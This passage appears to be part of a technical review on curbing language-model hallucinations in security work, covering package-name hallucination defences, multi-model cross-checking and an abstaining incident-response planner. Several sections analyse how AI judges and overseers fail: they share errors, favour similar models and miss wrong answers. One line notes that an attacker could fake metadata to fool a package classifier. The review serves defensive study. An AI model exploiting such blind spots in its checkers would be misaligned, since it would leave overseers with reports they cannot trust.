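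- Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score.
- Contrastive decoding subtracts a weaker model's scores from a stronger model's, which favours tokens that only the stronger model rates highly.
- DoLa makes a similar comparison between the early and late layers of a single model.
- Active layer-contrastive decoding (ALCD) makes DoLa's comparison only where the model is uncertain.
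- Nudging takes the next token from a second model whenever the first gives no token a probability above 0.4.

With default settings, the models invented 29.7% of their packages on average across the 32 combinations of model and language. Contrastive decoding lowered the rate in 19 combinations and raised it in the other 13, including all eight with a DeepSeek model, so the average hardly changed. Greedy decoding lowered the average to 25.6%, while DoLa raised it to 38.0%.

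The effect of nudging depended even more on the model. For the six models outside the DeepSeek family, the study's figures average 29.3% without nudging and 17.1% with it. For the two DeepSeek models, nudging raised the average from 31% to 55%, and 29% of the Rust programs that the larger one wrote had syntax errors.

RAG had the lowest average hallucination rate overall, at 18.1%, and reduced the rate for nearly every model in Python, Ruby and Rust. In JavaScript, it raised the rate for seven of the eight models, and the average rose by 12.7 percentage points, which a team testing RAG only in Python would have missed. The researchers suspect a problem with how their system retrieved npm packages.

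The researchers then told the models to install packages that do not exist. The paper's conclusion says that this raised the rate of false names by up to 58.1 points, which matches the figures for Mistral 7B in JavaScript. Its tables show a larger rise for Gemma 4B in the same language, from 14.6% to 88.6%. RAG or self-refinement did best in 29 of the 32 combinations, while the guided strategies gave little reliable protection. A false name in the prompt makes the same name more likely in the answer, and a method that only adjusts probabilities cannot check whether the package exists. RAG and self-refinement were also far from reliable. RAG reduced Gemma 4B's rate from 77.2% to 11.4% in Python, but only from 88.6% to 71.1% in JavaScript.

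Model editing changes the model itself, but much less of it than fine-tuning does. Liu and colleagues find the parts of the model that most affect whether it starts to write a false name or a real one. They then attach small sets of new parameters to the five most influential parts and train only the new parameters, on 50 prompts. The training raises the probability of real packages that the model had already named, lowers the probability of the false ones, and penalises changes to the model's other behaviour.

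They tested this on DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, with prompts selected because they usually produced false names. On prompts outside the training set, the average share of invented names fell from 44% to 15%. The rate fell less on tasks that the training had not covered, by about a third when the models wrote install commands and about an eighth when they wrote whole programs. Most HumanEval scores changed by less than two points, so editing seems to avoid much of the damage that fine-tuning did in the earlier tests. However, it offers no guarantee and, like PackMonitor, requires access to the model's internals.

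Liu and colleagues also record how many answers contain at least one real package. Their results show that a model can avoid inventing names by naming no packages at all. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 gave no false names in the install-command test, but it gave no real ones either. Qwen3 stopped naming packages when the researchers removed the part of their own training that rewards real packages. Papers that report a rate of invented names should therefore also report a count of real ones, as PackMonitor's paper does.

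### Real packages that are wrong for the job

Few of these experiments measured whether a real package suited the task. Liu and colleagues count a package as "valid" if it exists, whether or not it is the right one. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* made the most direct attempt to measure suitability. GPT-4o-mini wrote each prompt from the description of a popular package, and the researchers checked whether a model recommended that package. Averaged over the models and defences, the package was recommended for about 23% of the prompts. Only about 15% of all the recommended names were either that package or one of the nine with the most similar descriptions.

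The measure is harsh, because a package with a very different description may do the job just as well, and the results come from small models. But even with the worst defence in the study, most of the recommended names were real, so many of the recommendations outside the ten must also have been real packages, which an allowlist would have allowed.

A registered name may also be unsafe. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a detector that looks up each name on PyPI and passes the registered ones to a classifier. The classifier relies mainly on whether the PyPI entry lists any maintainers and links to a GitHub page. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, and Llama 3.3 70B as a backup, the detector flagged 179 of 823 names. Of the flagged names, 90 were on PyPI, and Raj and Sahu conclude that a lookup alone would have caught only half of the hallucinations.

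That probably overstates the problem. Of the 90 flags, 52 are for "pil", "faiss", "tabula", "camelot" or "skimage", which are import names that differ from the install name ("pil" is installed as Pillow). The same mismatch inflated Churilov's first figures. The detector collects names from both import lines and install commands, so a flag on "pil" is a false alarm if the name came from an import line, where it is correct, but justified if it came from an install command. Raj and Sahu do not report the two cases separately, and they did not check whether any of the registered packages was malicious.

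In another flagged case, a prompt asked for an invented package called "fastyamlparser", and Llama 3.1 recommended "fastyaml" instead. That name is on PyPI, and the classifier gave it a 99% probability of being fake. Constrained decoding could easily make the same wrong substitution, because "fastyaml" is a registered name and "fastyamlparser" begins with it.

The classifier needs more testing. A simple rule based on the same two details did just as well. The test sets contained between 2 and 12 false names per model. New packages from honest developers often lack the details the classifier uses, and an attacker could add a GitHub link in minutes. Raj and Sahu did not test the classifier against faked details.

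Hillah and colleagues look instead for recent registration and a blank author field. They tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, partly with prompts that asked for obscure or invented libraries by name. Ten of the resulting programs used one of two packages that had been on PyPI for less than six months and listed no author. A registry lookup accepts both packages because they exist. The detector gave each a 30% probability of being a problem, enough to ask for a review but not to block the installation. The researchers set the 30% by judgement, not measurement, and they do not claim that either package is malicious. In 1,134 programs for ordinary tasks, the six models imported no packages that did not exist, so a check of this kind would rarely find a problem in routine work with mainstream libraries.

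### Blocking a name or looking it up before installation

Constrained decoding and a registry lookup enforce the same rule if they use the same list, but a lookup just before installation covers more cases. It works with hosted models, requirements files, coding agents and names that people type themselves, provided every installation passes through it. It also uses the registry's current contents.

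A rejected name leaves the programmer without a package, so Raj and Sahu's system asks the model again. Out of 300 prompts, 114 produced a flagged name at first, and a retry fixed 28 of them. The larger backup model then fixed 14 of the 85 it attempted, which left 72 prompts with only a warning. The two models belong to the same family and often invented the same names, so a backup from another developer might do better, but Raj and Sahu did not try one. Some of the failures may also have been false alarms like "pil". Constrained decoding needs no retries and always returns a registered name.

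That can be a disadvantage, because an invented name is often a sign that the model is guessing. A lookup alerts the programmer to the guess, whereas a constraint replaces it with a real name that looks like any other recommendation. In PackMonitor's tests, unmodified DeepSeek-Coder produced 155 false names among 1,847, all of which a lookup would have caught. Under the constraint, the model has to write real names instead. If none of them suited the task, about 8% of its recommendations would be mistakes that no lookup could find. The researchers did not check the replacements, so the true figure is unknown. The software could record each time it blocks the model's most probable token, so that a person or a second model could review the resulting names.

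The lookup is the better choice for a team that can have only one of the two, because it covers more of the ways a package can be installed and leaves the model's guesses visible. Constrained decoding makes most sense as an addition for teams that run their own models and want fewer failed commands. With either method, replacing the full registry with a list of reviewed packages would improve security more than any improvement in enforcement.

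## Several models checking answers to security questions

A registry can show whether a package exists, but no such list answers most security questions, such as what to do about a suspicious email. Many people ask another model instead. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm GWI in which 36% of UK business leaders checked AI output with a different AI tool, and 56% had at some point relied on false or misleading AI output for a major decision. Databox (2026), a software vendor, found that 37% of business users had put the same question to a different AI, while 23% had recalculated the numbers from the source data.

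The cybersecurity membership body ISC2 (2026) surveyed 856 security professionals who use AI. Over the past year, 63% had spent more time reviewing or validating AI output, and 89% had seen AI recommendations lead to incorrect outcomes in their organisations. Surveys like this don't measure whether a second model catches the mistakes.

### Forty interview questions

*Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs* (Patwardhan, Vaidya and Kundu, 2025) tested cross-checking among seven models on 40 questions from a published list for cybersecurity job interviews. Thirty-three of the questions (including one duplicate) ask for facts, such as how encryption differs from hashing. The other seven describe a situation, such as receiving an email from one's bank with a link to fix an account problem, and ask what to do. The models were GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5, Gemini, Cohere, Llama 3 and two older ones, BLOOM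 and Meta's OPT. Because the models date from 2022 to 2024 and the questions are introductory, the results are weak evidence of how current models would do on hard questions.

The researchers began with consistency, meaning whether a model gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question. They argue that a model that always answers correctly must be consistent, so inconsistency is a sign of error. But a consistent model may be repeating the same mistake. OPT and BLOOM always returned identical text for the same prompt, yet the other models approved their answers least often.

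Software checked consistency by comparing every pair of a model's answers on four measures of textual similarity, two based on overlap in content and two on the order of characters. A model passed if its answers were similar enough on at least 80% of the questions. No model passed at the strictest setting. At the middle setting, when two of the four measures had to agree, only GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 passed on the factual questions.

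These measures do not capture meaning. If overlap is counted by word, "You should click the link" and "You should not click the link" pass all four measures at the middle setting. A low score also does not always indicate an error. When asked about the response codes of web applications, Cohere gave the same explanation at varying length, and its scores on two of the measures were lowest for that question.

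For the self-check, a model was given the question and its own answer and asked whether the answer was correct, yes or no. The software repeated this several times and accepted the answer if more than 80% of the responses were yes. Most models approved more than 80% of their own answers, and only BLOOM rejected many of its own. OPT did not respond with a yes or no, so it could not be used as a checker.

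In the cross-check, the researchers asked every other model the same yes/no question about each answer. An answer passed if enough of them approved it, but the paper gives the threshold as 80% of the other models in its text and 66% in its pseudo-code. With five checkers, both thresholds require four approvals. The paper charts each model's approval rates without listing them, but the researchers report that newer models did better than OPT and BLOOM. For most models, answers to the situational questions were approved less often than answers to the factual ones.

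When asked to explain the CIA triad (confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three basic aims of information security), OPT wrote about the Central Intelligence Agency. Four of the six models checking the answer rejected it, but GPT-3.5 and Cohere accepted it. Cohere also hallucinated, saying that the answer explained confidentiality, integrity and availability when it did not.

The other mistake concerned an electronic greeting card sent as an email attachment. OPT answered that one has to click on the attachment to get the card, and did not mention checking first that it was safe. Only GPT-4o mini rejected this answer. Gemini, GPT-3.5, Cohere and Llama 3 approved it, although all four had recognised the danger when they answered the question themselves. If BLOOM approved it too, as the paper implies, the answer had five approvals out of six and passed under either rule.

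Patwardhan and colleagues did not score the answers or the checkers' verdicts against an answer key, so the experiment does not measure how often the checkers approved wrong answers or rejected correct ones. Checkers that approved every answer would have given every model a perfect score. The low approval for OPT and BLOOM suggests that the checkers distinguished good answers from bad ones to some extent. The researchers conclude that their methods detect hallucinations effectively but become less reliable as questions become more abstract. The greeting-card case supports the claim about abstract questions, but the claim that the methods are effective needs a test scored against an answer key.

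### Forms of cross-checking

The greeting-card case also suggests that how a team uses the second model matters. The same four models answered the question correctly themselves but were wrong when they judged somebody else's answer.

The simplest form of cross-checking is to ask another model for a yes/no verdict on an answer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits Zheng and colleagues with establishing the use of language models as judges in 2023. A verdict is short, so it takes little compute to generate, but the judge sees the proposed answer without first answering the question itself, and a fluent answer may sway it.

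Another approach is to have the second model answer the question without seeing the first answer, and then compare the two. This grew out of self-consistency, a self-checking method published by Wang and colleagues in 2023, which samples one model several times and takes the most common answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) replaces the repeated samples with one answer from each of several models, groups equivalent answers, and selects the largest group. According to *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025), this helps when a model invents the same answer every time, because the model looks reliable when it checks itself but other models can outvote it.

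Answers are easy to compare when they are multiple-choice letters or CVE identifiers. When they are paragraphs of advice, a person or, often, another model has to decide whether two differently worded answers agree. Disagreement can also be useful in itself. The planner in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026) abstains if its own proposals are too inconsistent.

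A majority vote can combine either verdicts or independent answers. Kohli recounts that Verga and colleagues proposed panels of smaller, varied models in 2024 and found that these panels judged better than a single large model on six datasets. In a debate, the models read each other's answers, criticise them and revise their own. *CORTEX* (2025), which describes a system for sorting security alerts, traces this method to Du and colleagues (2023) and Liang and colleagues (2024). A debate can expose a bad argument that a vote would miss. But agreement after a debate is weaker evidence than agreement between independent answers, because the models have influenced each other.

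### What a vote gains

The case for voting goes back to the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If every voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently, the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows, and that probability approaches 1.

Suppose three models each answer yes/no questions wrongly 10% of the time. The majority is wrong when at least two of them are. If their errors are independent, the probability is

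3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. If the three models always fail on the same questions, the majority is wrong 10% of the time and the two extra models add nothing. Partial overlap already does a lot of damage. If half of each model's errors fall on questions that defeat all three, and the rest are independent, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time.

A majority vote can also be wrong more often than the most accurate model in the group. If one model errs 5% of the time and the other two each err 20% of the time, the majority errs 5.6% of the time even when the errors are independent.

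The same arithmetic applies to checkers. The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a checker that misses 20% of the wrong answers and rejects 5% of the correct ones.

| Check | Miss rate | False rejection rate | Wrong answers that pass | Right answers lost | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 20% | 5% | 20 | 45 | 2.3% |
| Majority of three independent checkers | 10.4% | 0.7% | 10 | 7 | 1.2% |
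| Approval by all three independent checkers | 0.8% | 14.3% | 1 | 128 | 0.1% |
| Majority of three identical checkers | 20% | 5% | 20 | 45 | 2.3% |
| One checker that shares many of the first model's errors | 60% | 5% | 60 | 45 | 6.6% |

Extra checkers don't help if they all make the same errors. A checker that shares errors with the model that wrote the answer has a higher miss rate, which almost triples the residual error rate in the last row. Adding more such checkers makes this worse, because a majority vote of three checkers that each miss 60% of the wrong answers would miss 65% of them. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) uses majority votes to lower the chance of selecting a hallucination, but this works only if each judge accepts fewer than half of the wrong answers.

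### How often models share errors

None of the main measurements of shared errors uses security questions, but they cover hundreds of models and several kinds of task. In the largest, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

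When two models both answered a Helm question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random choice among them would produce agreement a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Whatever the cause, a second model that gives the same wrong answer is no use to a security team as a check.

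Having the same developer accounted for only a little of the overlap in models' errors. After allowing for other factors, it raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2.2 points on Helm. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for judging the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because a wrong answer that both gave counted as correct. This overrating was strongest for models from the judge's own provider. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked right answers as wrong when their own answers were wrong. A small, cheap model that checks a stronger one in this way will therefore reject many correct answers.

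Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied judges that give verdicts. Earlier work had shown that models favour their own output, and a common precaution is to choose a different model as judge. Goel and colleagues asked whether judges also favour models that merely resemble them. To measure resemblance, they corrected for the fact that two accurate models agree often by chance:

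similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they do so on 91%, the score is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The researchers' own measure, CAPA, refines this score by counting two different wrong answers as disagreement and using the probabilities that the models assign to each option.

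Nine judges then used only their own knowledge to mark 39 models' free-text answers to difficult questions. The correlation between a judge's marks and its similarity to the model it was marking averaged 0.84. This is partly because better models are both more accurate and more similar to the judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

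One of their examples allows a rough estimate of a miss rate. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as judge, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, although that model got only 41% right in a multiple-choice version of the test. If it did equally well in free text, the judge accepted at least 30 of every 59 wrong answers, a miss rate of at least 51%. The same calculation gives a minimum of 33% for Llama 3.1 70B, which was 51% accurate and had 67% of its answers marked correct. These models date from 2024 and the questions were hard for them, but a miss rate of 60% is plausible.

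Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones make more similar mistakes, even when different developers built them. They describe this as a correlation and do not claim to have found the cause.

Two studies from 2026 estimate how many independent judges a group of models is equivalent to when the models share errors. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, the group provides about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. Kohli applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

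The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Difficulty explained little of the overlap in the judges' errors. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct and deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of the answers counted as errors are defensible readings.

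Unanimous answers were still more likely to be correct. All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and 90.9% of those answers were correct. A team that acted only on unanimous answers would have cut its error rate from 28% to 9% but left two thirds of the cases undecided. Nine independent judges of this quality would almost never have all given the same wrong answer, but these nine did on 29 pairs.

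*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The judges chose the better of two responses, and the table shows the results for 400 pairs from the RewardBench benchmark.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
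| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The majority vote of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right on 93.3% of pairs, little better than the models' average. If each model had erred independently on 8% of pairs, the majority would have been right on about 98%. On 300 pairs from a second dataset, which concerns safety, the three models averaged 71% and their majority scored 68%, with ties counted as errors.

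Choosing judges from different companies did not help here. Among the leading models, the correlation was 0.42 between judges from different companies and 0.40 between the three Gemini models. Between a leading model and a small open one, it was 0.07. Adding the five small models to the six leading ones raised the accuracy of the vote on RewardBench from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached on their own. On the safety dataset, where the leading models were weaker, the mixed group's vote was the most accurate. The claim in the paper's introduction that mixing gives the highest accuracy therefore holds for only one of the two datasets.

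### Votes on security tasks

Security researchers have tried voting mainly on whether program code contains a vulnerability. *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (2025) used ten models, including small ones such as Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and required 70% of them to agree. Seven of the ten models found more vulnerabilities alone than the group did in one detection test, and nine did in another.

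A strict threshold makes missed flaws likely even without shared errors. If ten independent models each spot a flaw 60% of the time, at least seven will spot it only 38% of the time. The group did better at confirming that a patch had removed a flaw, where it beat seven of the ten models. The models that detected the most flaws tended to do poorly at this task, presumably because they were quick to call any code vulnerable. So a strict threshold reduces false alarms but misses more threats. A team that is more worried about missed threats could send a case to a person whenever as few as two or three models raise a warning.

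The gains from voting come from cases where models disagree. In *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection*, Sun et al. (2025) found that combined models were consistently more accurate than single models on such code samples. But on one of their datasets, these samples had so little influence that overall scores barely improved.

*Large Language Model based Smart Contract Auditing with LLMBugScanner* (2025) reports a similar pattern for smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain. A group of models corrected some of a single DeepSeek model's errors, mostly on two types of flaw, but it did not fix the hard cases. When both the group's verdict and DeepSeek's were wrong, the group's members agreed with each other very little. This is more encouraging than the results on general questions, because an auditor could have taken the disagreement as a warning not to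 rely on the verdict.

### What makes a checker useful

Giving the checker different evidence is a better option than using a different brand of model, which adds little independence. Two models that answer from memory may have learned the same mistake from the same text. All five of Churilov's models invented 104 of the same package names, which suggests that this happens. A checker that can read the server's software list or the vendor's security notice does not depend on that memory. *CORTEX* likewise calls for verification based on external evidence in alert triage.

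Evidence also makes the checker's task easier. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* notes that models are often perfect judges of whether an answer exactly matches a given single word. Checking whether a program is on a list is a similar task, unlike judging whether advice is good. Goel and colleagues see promise in using models as overseers where a solution is easier to validate than to produce. For example, the team can run a proposed search command on old logs and show the checker the result.

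But the greeting-card case showed that judging an answer is not always easier than writing one. The four models may have approved the unsafe answer because clicking on the attachment is something a person could do, and the prompt asked only whether the answer was "correct". Two possible remedies, which Patwardhan and colleagues did not test, are to have the checker write its own answer first and then list the differences, or to ask it a narrower question, such as whether the advice could lead someone to open a malicious file.

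Using a judge from a different provider is still sensible where it costs little, because judges score models from their own provider most leniently, but it shouldn't count as a second independent opinion. More complex ways of counting votes don't solve the problem either. Kohli tried methods that give more weight to reliable judges, and they recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Hossain and colleagues built a selector that uses 100 examples labelled by people to choose a voting rule, and it chose a plain majority vote on all eight factuality datasets they tested.

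The labelled examples also let a team measure how many errors its own checker misses. If the model is fairly good, a random sample of 100 answers will contain too few wrong ones for this. With 10 wrong answers in the sample and 2 of them missed, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 3% to 56%. With 100 wrong answers and 20 missed, the range narrows to between 13% and 29%. The wrong answers should be real mistakes by the team's own model, since a checker may easily spot errors that a person made up and still make the same mistakes as the model.

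## An incident-response planner that abstains when its proposals disagree

Incident response means stopping an attack on a computer network, finding out how far it got and restoring the damaged systems. A language model can plan this work from logs and alerts, but it may hallucinate some of the steps. In February 2026 Kim Hammar, Tansu Alpcan and Emil Lupu published *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, which describes a planner that relies mainly on the model checking itself. A single model proposes several actions and predicts the result of each. If the predictions disagree too much, the planner abstains, gathers outside evidence and has the model try again. The finished plan goes to a human operator as advice.

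### What counts as a hallucinated action

An incident is over when the team has contained the attack, assessed its extent, preserved the evidence, evicted the attacker, hardened the system against a repeat and restored services. In one of the researchers' test incidents, ransomware had infected a server running Windows XP. Their reference plan has six actions: disconnect the server and block the address that controls the ransomware, check the network for other infected machines, copy the server's disk as evidence, wipe it, upgrade all the servers, and restore the data from a backup. Some attacks need fewer actions. For example, filtering the traffic of a denial-of-service attack can both contain it and evict the attacker.

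The researchers call an action hallucinated if it does not reduce the expected time to recovery, measured in actions, assuming that every later action is the best available. Patching a flaw that the server does not have is a hallucination by this definition. So is shutting down a machine unrelated to the attack, which creates a new outage to repair. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) describes an earlier version of the planner, which counted only actions that leave the remaining time unchanged as hallucinations. That definition would not have included the needless shutdown.

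Under this definition, an action that isn't useful counts as hallucinated even if the model has made no false claim. Making a second copy of the evidence would count, but a helpful action with a false explanation would not. Whether an action counts also depends on how the attacker behaves, which the operator does not know during an incident. The planner therefore treats disagreement among the model's own predictions as a sign that an action may be hallucinated.

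### How the planner decides

At each step the model reads the logs, a description of the system and a list of the actions already taken, and proposes three possible next actions. For each one, it predicts how many more actions the recovery would need afterwards. The planner then calculates

consistency = exp(−β × average squared distance of the predictions from their mean)

The consistency is 1 if all the predictions are the same and falls towards 0 as they spread out. The constant β, which the researchers set to 0.9, determines how fast it falls. If the consistency is above a threshold, also 0.9 in the experiments, the planner accepts the action with the shortest predicted recovery, and otherwise it abstains.

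Suppose the model predicts 5, 5 and 6 more actions. The mean is 5.33, and the squared distances from it are 0.11, 0.11 and 0.44, which average 0.22. The consistency is exp(−0.9 × 0.22), or 0.82, so the planner abstains.

The test is strict. If the predictions are whole numbers, the planner accepts an action only when all three are identical. The 2025 version averaged three simulated recoveries for each prediction, so its predictions could be fractions, and 5, 5 and 5.67 would just pass. But in the paper's own example of similar predictions, the model proposes isolating a database server, blocking an attacker's address or updating the firewall, and predicts 10, 12 and 11 more actions, respectively. The consistency is 0.55, so the planner would abstain even though the model expects all three actions to work.

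The formula compares only the actions' predicted outcomes, so three unrelated actions with equal predictions count as perfectly consistent. But if the model predicts that one action will be much better than the others, with predictions of 3, 6 and 6, the consistency is only 0.17 and the planner abstains. When the planner does accept an action, the three predictions are so close that choosing the action with the shortest one makes little difference.

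After abstaining, the planner gets feedback on the action it would otherwise have chosen. The feedback can come from a security expert, a database or a digital twin, which is a virtual replica of the network where the action can run without harming the real one. The planner adds the feedback to the prompt, and the model proposes three new actions. This is called in-context learning because the model uses the new information without changing its parameters.

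The loop repeats until the proposals are consistent enough or an operator stops it. The researchers suggest stopping after 2 to 10 rounds. They prove that the loop eventually succeeds, but the proof assumes that the model weighs evidence exactly as probability theory prescribes and that the feedback is an unbiased numerical score. In the experiments, the feedback was a written explanation of why the action was or was not effective. The model usually found a near-optimal action within eight rounds.

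### Setting the threshold from 100 bad cases

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that use known cases to give guarantees about new ones. The researchers gave the model example incidents and checked its actions by hand. They collected 100 sets of proposals from which the planner would have chosen a hallucinated action if it couldn't abstain, and sorted the sets by consistency.

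To let through at most 5% of such cases, the method sets the threshold at the 96th smallest value, because 101 × 0.95 is 95.95, which rounds up to 96. A new bad case from the same source is equally likely to fall into any of the 101 positions before, between and after the 100 known values. Five of those positions are above the 96th value, so the planner accepts the new case with probability 5/101, or just under 5%.

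If new cases resemble the calibration cases, the planner therefore lets through at most 5% of the cases that would yield a hallucinated action. This guarantee holds on average over all the sets of 100 that the researchers might have collected. For any one set, the true figure could plausibly be between 2% and 9%.

This does not limit the share of bad actions among those the planner takes, because the calibration includes no good cases and so cannot control how many of them pass. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 cases are bad and 15 of these get through:

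| Good cases accepted, out of 700 | Bad cases accepted, out of 300 | Bad share of accepted actions |
|---|---|---|
| 420 | 15 | 3.4% |
| 70 | 15 | 17.6% |
| 35 | 15 | 30% |

The last row shows the planner using a random number instead of the consistency score. It would accept 5% of the good cases and 5% of the bad ones, so the guarantee would hold but the check would be useless. The researchers present the fact that their guarantee holds for any consistency function as an advantage, but it also means the guarantee is no evidence that a particular function can tell good actions from bad ones.

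Retries weaken the protection further, because the 5% applies to a single set of proposals. If feedback does not help and the proposals stay bad, each new round gives a bad action another chance to pass. If that chance were an independent 5% per round, a bad action would get through within eight rounds about a third of the time.

### Other limits that a threshold can guarantee

The planner adapts a method that Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues described in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024). They had Gemini Pro, a 2023 model, answer each question several times and judge how many of the answers agreed. If too few did, the system abstained. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) had used a similar rule a few months earlier, with a threshold tuned on example questions.

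Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues calibrate on right and wrong answers together, and limit wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains. In the table above, this share is 1.5% (15 in 1,000) in every row. One of their tests used questions about when a person could have visited a certain place. With a limit of 10% and 3,200 calibration examples, the system answered 8.2% of the questions wrongly and abstained on 11.7%, so 9.3% of the answers it gave were wrong. With 15 calibration examples, it abstained on about half of the questions.

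Neither guarantee covers the residual error rate, which *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) aims to control. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) has the same aim but gives no formal guarantee for cases that differ from those used to set the threshold.

A weak model that can abstain may still give many wrong answers, and it may have to abstain often to meet an error limit. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) reports that its method did better than the alternatives on six datasets, yet on average a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives a minimum for how often a system must abstain to meet a given limit. In the simplest version of the argument, a model that is wrong in 30% of cases must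 abstain in at least 25% of all cases to keep wrong answers to 5% of all cases.

### Tests on 25 incidents

The researchers tested the planner on 25 incidents from four public datasets of attacks. The planner used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that they had fine-tuned for incident response. They compared it with the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, which were leading models in 2025 but have since been replaced by newer ones.

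The planner needed an average of 12.02 actions to recover from an incident, compared with 16.21 for Gemini, the next best model. The probability of a hallucinated action was 0.06 without abstention and 0.02 with it. The planner asks for feedback only when it abstains, so this difference reflects the combined effect of abstention and feedback. It asked for feedback an average of 2.24 times, apparently per incident, and 1.13 of those requests were unnecessary.

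With a 2% error rate per action, a plan of 12 actions has about a 22% chance of containing at least one hallucinated action, if the errors are independent. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) points out more generally that a guarantee for each step does not hold for the whole chain. If each step has at most a 5% chance of failing, the chance of a failure somewhere in three steps can be as high as 15%.

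The 2% is also higher than the calibration implies. Suppose 60 of 1,000 proposed actions are hallucinated, as in the test without abstention. With a 5% limit, about 3 should get through. The rate of 1.13 unnecessary requests for every 12 or so accepted actions suggests that the planner rejected about 9% of the 940 good proposals, which would leave about 855. Bad actions should then make up less than 0.4% of those accepted. The retries may explain part of the gap, or the test incidents may have differed from the calibration cases. The sample is also small, since 2% of the actions in 25 incidents is only about six.

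### Where the lead over larger models comes from

The paper does not mention giving the general models any feedback. Gemini's score of 16.21 is the same as in the 2025 paper, which had no feedback loop, so the researchers probably reused the earlier results. The 2025 planner, which could not abstain or ask for feedback, had already scored 13.46, so about two thirds of the lead over Gemini predates the new features. The remaining improvement, from 13.46 to 12.02, is only slightly larger than the typical variation between runs of the 2025 planner.

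Fine-tuning made a much bigger difference. Without it, the 2025 planner needed 25.68 actions, far more than Gemini. To build the training set, Hammar and colleagues attacked their own test network, wrote 500 examples from the resulting logs and chose the correct responses by hand. They then used Gemini 2.5 and o3, two of the models the planner outperformed in the comparison, to generate similar examples until they had 68,000.

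One of the four test datasets, CSLE-IDS-2024, comes from earlier work by Hammar. Its attacks include SambaCry, Shellshock and the exploitation of a flaw called CVE-2015-1427, and the researchers had used all three to make the training examples. This is also where the 2025 planner had by far its largest lead:

| Test dataset | Actions needed by the 2025 planner | Actions needed by the best general model | Lead |
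|---|---|---|---|
| CTU-Malware-2014 | 14.22 | 14.39 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.17 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 12.78 | 12.71 (o3) | −0.07 |
| AIT-IDS-V2-2022 | 14.41 | 15.53 (Gemini 2.5) | 1.12 |
| CSLE-IDS-2024 | 12.41 | 16.71 (Gemini 2.5) | 4.30 |

The overlap may not explain the whole lead on CSLE-IDS-2024, but on two of the other datasets the planner was no better than the best general model. The 2026 version had the shortest recovery time on all four datasets. A planner that matches a model almost fifty times its size is still useful to a team that wants to keep incident data on its own machines.

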